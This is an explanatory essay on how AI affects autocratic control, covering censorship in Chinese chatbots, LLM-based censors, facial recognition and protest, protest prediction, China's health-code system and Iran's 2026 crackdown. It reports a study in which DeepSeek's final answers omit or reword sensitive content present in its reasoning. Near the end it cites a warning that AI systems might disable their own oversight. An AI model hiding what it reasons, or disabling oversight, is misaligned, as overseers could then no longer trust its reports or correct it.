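### How Chinese models answer political questions

Censored training data can bias a chatbot, and so can the company that builds it, by making it avoid certain subjects. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required companies to do this for services offered to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to find out how much each contributes to the bias.

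Researchers asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused to answer between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%.

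Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that left out the key facts. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan made few errors of this kind but refused most often. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer could come from censorship or ordinary AI error, and the count doesn't separate the two.

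To see whether training data explained the gap, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have been much more open in English. They refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that they weren't just worse at answering questions. Of the Chinese models in the study, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the regulations took effect.

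This suggests that deliberate intervention by companies matters more than censored training data, at least for refusals. A model is also unlikely to learn to refuse from newspapers and encyclopedias, because their writers don't apologise for being unable to discuss a subject. The case is weaker for subtler bias, because a model uses much the same weights in Chinese and English, so a slant learned from Chinese text could show up in English too. Pan and Xu say their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM's academic origins, for example, might explain its openness.

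Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it generated first. Sensitive content often appeared in the reasoning but was missing from the answer or reworded there. The model had evidently retained this information despite censorship of the Chinese internet.

Censorship has not stopped Chinese companies from building good models. Pan and Xu write that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, matched the most advanced American models at a fraction of the cost. In an interview with Truex, Pan and Roberts said that Chinese models perform very well on the non-political tasks that most people use them for. This is unsurprising, since censors have little reason to delete material on subjects like chemistry, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that censorship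 will hold back Chinese AI as a whole.

Politics occasionally interferes with other tasks. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall when it reached something about Mao and deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices and opening times. It has also refused to analyse Chinese legal documents for Roberts, or got them wrong. Pan says nobody knows how common such failures are, and they could matter more in software that other companies build on Chinese models. An official who asks for a summary of lawsuits against local governments might miss information the leadership needs.

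### Censors built on language models

Yang's result may not hold for a censor built on a large language model. An ordinary classifier learns only from its labelled posts, but a large language model has usually been trained on a great deal of uncensored text from the open internet before it is used for censorship. That text should help it in the same way the Twitter posts helped Yang's classifier, and there is far more of it. An official may also be able to describe in a sentence what the model should flag, without first collecting thousands of examples.

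The refusals that Pan and Xu found are indirect evidence that this can work. To refuse questions about Liu Xiaobo and answer questions about less sensitive subjects, a system has to tell them apart, which is most of a censor's job. But Pan and Xu asked about people and events that the censors had known about for years. Yang's prediction is about posts that nobody expected, and a system's skill at recognising old taboos is weak evidence of how it would handle those posts.

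The more recent *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (Ze, Hu and Prodani, 2025) compares several ways of predicting whether Weibo would censor a post. The best was BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, which had learned from general text before the researchers trained it on the censorship task. This supports the idea that training on general text first helps. But Ze and colleagues tested whether censorship is predictable, and did not vary the amount of repression behind the data. A direct test of Yang's claim would train one version of a large language model on examples from a mildly repressed population and another on examples from a severely repressed one, then compare how many frank posts each version caught in a crisis.

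Roberts suggested to Truex that if the government uses its own AI to find sensitive posts, and that AI has been made bad at politics, it may be bad at censorship too. The DeepSeek audit suggests that this would be easy to avoid. If the suppression mostly affects the final answer, a censorship office can use a version without it. That would no longer work if companies also removed forbidden material from the training data, and the state has begun to push them in this direction. The regulations require them to ensure that training data are lawful, and Pan and Xu quote an official report from 2025 that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. A model trained without any text on a forbidden subject couldn't tell citizens about it and would also have trouble recognising it in their posts.

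New forms of protest would still be hard for AI to censor. Law gives the example of the people who held up blank sheets of paper in 2022 to protest COVID restrictions, and writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". A large language model could probably flag pictures of blank paper within minutes of being told to, while an older classifier would need new examples and retraining. But someone would still have to notice what the paper meant, decide it was dangerous and be willing to report it to a superior.

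## Deployed systems: what surveillance and censorship have done in practice

The strongest evidence against the skeptics comes from Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the software reduced unrest. They matched records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software. The unrest records came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

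### Facial recognition and protest

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading. Police bought more of the software in the three months after unrest, and places that have just had unrest tend to have further unrest. Cities with more AI could therefore have more protests even if the AI prevented some.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. When people in many cities share a grievance, local weather helps determine where they protest. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measurements, such as thunder and visibility, that best predicted unrest, allowing for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether the same favourable weather for protest led to less unrest where the police already owned more AI.

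Where the police had more AI, good protest weather raised unrest by less. The study measured unrest in standard deviations, a unit based on how much it usually varies. Where the police had an average amount of AI, a given improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. High-resolution cameras bought together with AI cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

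The main estimate is not very precise, and is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of its four versions. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying more technology. But the police didn't buy AI at random. A force that invests in it may also recruit more informers or pay off more complainants, and the contracts wouldn't show that.

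These findings contradict any general claim that AI weakens autocracies. They are consistent with Yang's experiment with censored posts, because facial recognition doesn't need honest opinions and works just as well on people who are afraid. But when police prevent a protest, they also deprive the central government of a warning. Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that news of local unrest helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition keeps angry villagers at home, their grievance remains and the central government is less likely to hear of it.

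The firms also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The firm's chance of starting to export also roughly tripled. Most of the new products were improvements rather than major inventions, but the result makes it hard to argue that repression holds back this kind of AI. Beraja and colleagues don't believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

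### Predicting protests from social media

A government can also learn about protests before they happen by reading what people post. In 2013, some residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government noticed, declared that weekend working days and required students to be at school. A few hundred people turned up, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

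Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, studied how well such monitoring could work. They had 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, about 95% of everything published there, and a list of 545 large protests, strikes and riots. They write in a summary for ProMarket, an economics website, that they predicted these events a day ahead, but they tested an alarm system on only 130 strikes and 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations. The system raised an alarm whenever anyone in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) used one of a set of keywords. It caught 115 of the strikes and 42 of the demonstrations the day before they happened.

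This alarm flagged about 104,000 of the 346,000 combinations of prefecture and day to catch the 115 strikes, or roughly 900 for every strike. False alarms again far outnumber real events because the events are rare, but here each one takes only a little over a minute to check. Qin and colleagues estimate that checking three years of strike alarms for the whole country would take 2,080 hours, or one person working full-time for a year. The calibration dilemma is much milder when the police read the flagged posts before acting against the people who wrote them.

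Qin and colleagues chose strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations because censors were less likely to have deleted posts about them. A ruler would care more about predicting riots and anti-government protests. Posts about these events also increased the day before they happened, but the average for violent conflicts rose only from 0.7 to 3.4 posts per prefecture, a weak signal.

The study also supports the skeptics, because the monitoring worked at a time when people could speak fairly freely. The collection contained 382,000 posts matching keywords for violent conflict and more than 2.5 million matching keywords for protest. People who wrote about these subjects kept posting about as much as other users, and Qin and colleagues concluded that most didn't seem afraid. They acknowledge that strict censorship would make social media less useful for surveillance. Some clues would remain even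 if people were afraid, because many of the useful posts came from bystanders and mentioned the coming event only indirectly.

Allowing that much speech is risky for the regime. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) found that social media also spread protests and strikes from one city to another, despite the censorship. A government that silences such posts may therefore have fewer protests, but it loses early warnings and may have less idea where the next protest will start.

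Monitoring officials through social media worked less well. Qin and colleagues found that, of 200 politicians whom the government later charged with corruption, 133 had not been mentioned in any post about corruption two months or more beforehand. Investigating every politician who had been mentioned in such a post would have meant investigating 192 people, 67 of whom were later charged. The charges are also an uncertain guide to who was corrupt, because the leadership may prosecute officials for political reasons.

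### Automated censors

In *AI-tocracy*, which shares its main title with the police study, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined censorship software built and sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions often differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They conclude that its main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, which helps the state control information in other ways.

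Disagreement between the software and human censors doesn't prove that the software is worse, because the humans work very fast and may make mistakes. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes senior reviewers who checked around 50,000 items a day, or about half a second each over eight hours. But the disagreement strengthens the doubt about Yang's experiment, which relied on one company's model for the censor's judgments.

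Profiling may also matter more than deletion. A system that fails to delete an angry post can still record who wrote it and what else that person has written. The regime then gets some use from the post, as long as people are still willing to write such posts.

Language models are now part of this work. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a large language model that flags sensitive content. They include a complaint about rural poverty, a report about a corrupt Party member and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from business owners. The system's builders evidently had plenty of frank examples, despite decades of censorship. A well-informed leadership would also want to read these complaints. Officials could use the same model to delete them or to put them in a daily report to Beijing, and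 the leak doesn't show how often they do the latter.

Police use language models as well. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes how models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. The models can also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. In March 2025, the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out some decisions itself, and the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang were its first users. Weber gives a hypothetical case in which the system tracks down demonstrators and blocks their travel. People still set the system's goals and approve important decisions.

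### Can cameras bypass lying officials?

Weber's most direct challenge to the skeptics is that AI could free Beijing from depending on dishonest subordinates. The Communist Party hopes for what Weber calls "one-screen governance", in which leaders watch events across the country without waiting for reports to pass through layers of officials. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, and two regional systems, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, already combine data from areas with more than 20% of the population. Local officials seeking promotion would find it harder to hide a riot or invent a success if leaders could see events directly.

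This would help with events visible from the street. Mao might have learned something from pictures of empty granaries. But much of what a government needs to know, such as whether a bank is solvent or why a crowd is angry, doesn't appear on camera. Officials must still enter many of the records that the system combines with the video, and they can falsify those as easily as before.

During the pandemic, a phone app in China gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop its owner from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province ran into trouble after a corruption scandal, and depositors planned to travel and protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them.

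Someone monitoring the system nationally would have seen a group of people who appeared to pose a health risk. Cameras could have confirmed that they were staying at home, as people with red codes should. To find the truth, someone would have needed a reason to compare the codes with medical tests or bank records. The system also gave local officials a new power to immobilise critics without sending police. The protests continued, however, and in July a demonstration over the frozen accounts ended in violence.

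Henan shows that one-screen governance can fail, but not how often it does. The health code was mostly a set of rules attached to a database, and a better system might flag a sudden cluster of red codes among customers of the same bank. Weber also points out that if one-screen governance worked, it would create a political problem for Beijing, which has long let citizens blame local officials for their troubles. Beijing would lose that excuse once people believed the leadership could see everything.

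### The protests against zero-covid

The largest recent failure of Chinese surveillance came in November 2022, when thousands of people protested against the Covid lockdowns. On 13 October, a man had hung banners from a bridge in Beijing calling for elections and the removal of Xi Jinping. On 24 November, ten people died in a fire in a high-rise block in Ürümqi, and many people blamed the lockdown. The biggest protests followed in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away.

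It is hard to say that AI failed to warn the leadership, because no system could have predicted the fire, and neither Weber nor Anastasopoulos and Lian describe what the monitoring systems were reporting that autumn. There was a failure of information only if Xi did not know how much people hated the lockdowns, and he may have known and kept them anyway.

AI failed to deter the protesters, who must have known there were cameras everywhere. In Kuran's terms, the fire pushed many people past their tipping points at once, and a system good at identifying individuals is less frightening to someone surrounded by thousands of others. But the police could still go after people later. The government eased its restrictions on 7 December, partly because of economic and administrative strain, and meanwhile detained or pressured some of the protesters.

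This doesn't conflict with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues measured mostly local events up to 2020, and found that unrest fell but did not end. Police AI may prevent many small protests about unpaid wages or seized land but still be unable to stop one that starts in several cities at once. If fewer small protests also give the government less warning, large ones could surprise it more, although nobody has measured whether this happens.

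A 2024 episode is better evidence of a failure to interpret data. Students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometres at night to the old city of Kaifeng for breakfast, and within weeks tens of thousands had joined in. They rode openly, waved Chinese flags and had no political demands. According to Weber, the authorities had watched the rides through cameras and drones for weeks, but the size of the crowds still shocked them, and they abruptly stopped the rides in November.

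### Iran in January 2026

A currency collapse and the protests that followed gave Iran's government eleven days to see that it was in trouble before huge crowds marched against the Islamic Republic on 8 January 2026. The protests began on 28 December 2025 and had spread to at least 46 cities when UN News (2026) reported on them in their third week. More than 40 people had reportedly died by 7 January. On the evening of the 8 January marches, the internet and mobile networks went dark.

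Iran's best-known use of AI surveillance began after the protests of 2022, when the government installed cameras to detect women who weren't covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many women went on defying the rule, and that the cameras didn't stop millions of people from joining the protests in January. The cameras failed as a deterrent, but this is little evidence about whether AI can forecast unrest, because they weren't installed to do that. Shutting down the networks also cut off much of the online data that a forecasting system would have needed.

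The security forces then killed a great many protesters, but the toll is disputed. On 21 January, Iran's government announced 3,117 deaths and blamed many of them on "rioters" (De Ruiter, *Iran offers first government-issued death toll from security crackdown on protesters*, 2026). Iran Human Rights documented at least 3,428 killings and warned that the real number was much higher (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). By 27 January, a US-based rights group had confirmed more than 6,000 deaths and was investigating over 17,000 more (AFP, *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*, 2026).

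The highest figure, more than 36,500 killed in two days, came from Iran International, a television channel based abroad. Outlets including the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo carried it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, which is possible but well above what any of these groups had confirmed. In September, a United Nations mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026).

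The regime survived these protests by shooting people. It is hard to tell from later events how secure the crackdown had made the regime, because a new wave of American and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February.

### Governing badly and staying in power

The Iranian government's survival illustrates the main objection to the skeptics' argument, which is that a misinformed government can rule badly for a long time without being overthrown. The Communist Party still rules China, despite the famine that false harvest figures helped to cause under Mao. Xi stayed in power after the humiliating reversal of zero-covid. If AI magnifies rulers' mistakes, their subjects will usually suffer first.

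A mistake endangers the ruler only if people can act on their anger and the soldiers and police won't stop them. Force also saves the ignorant ruler in the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors. East Germany's rulers had plenty of informers in 1989, but they fell without a massacre. Iran's rulers were willing to order one and found enough people to carry it out, including foreign militias, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Foreigners may be more willing than local soldiers to fire on a crowd, since the local soldiers could have relatives or neighbours in it.

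Autocrats now need large numbers of people to enforce their orders, and some of those people may refuse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI could remove this limit, because machines that could patrol, arrest and kill would not refuse. A ruler with such machines could put down a revolt even if he were wrong about almost everything.

China has not reached that point. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers matter more to the Party's control than cameras or AI. Weber agrees that a knock on the door intimidates people more than a sensor does. In March 2025, the police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that works alongside drones and driverless cars. Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and the official maxim is "digital assistants, not digital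 deciders".

There are small signs of the shift Amodei fears. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of their recruits took desk jobs rather than patrol jobs. These changes save labour, but the police still need officers to face a crowd.

Robots would create new dangers for a ruler. Whoever controlled their software could turn them against him, and Weber warns that AI systems might disable their own oversight or make errors that nobody understands. A dictator might therefore trade the risk of a mutiny for that of a coup by a few engineers or generals. He could still be safer, since a few people are easier to watch than an army. But everyone else would be worse off, because the fear that soldiers might refuse to shoot is one of the few reasons a dictator has to correct a policy that people hate.
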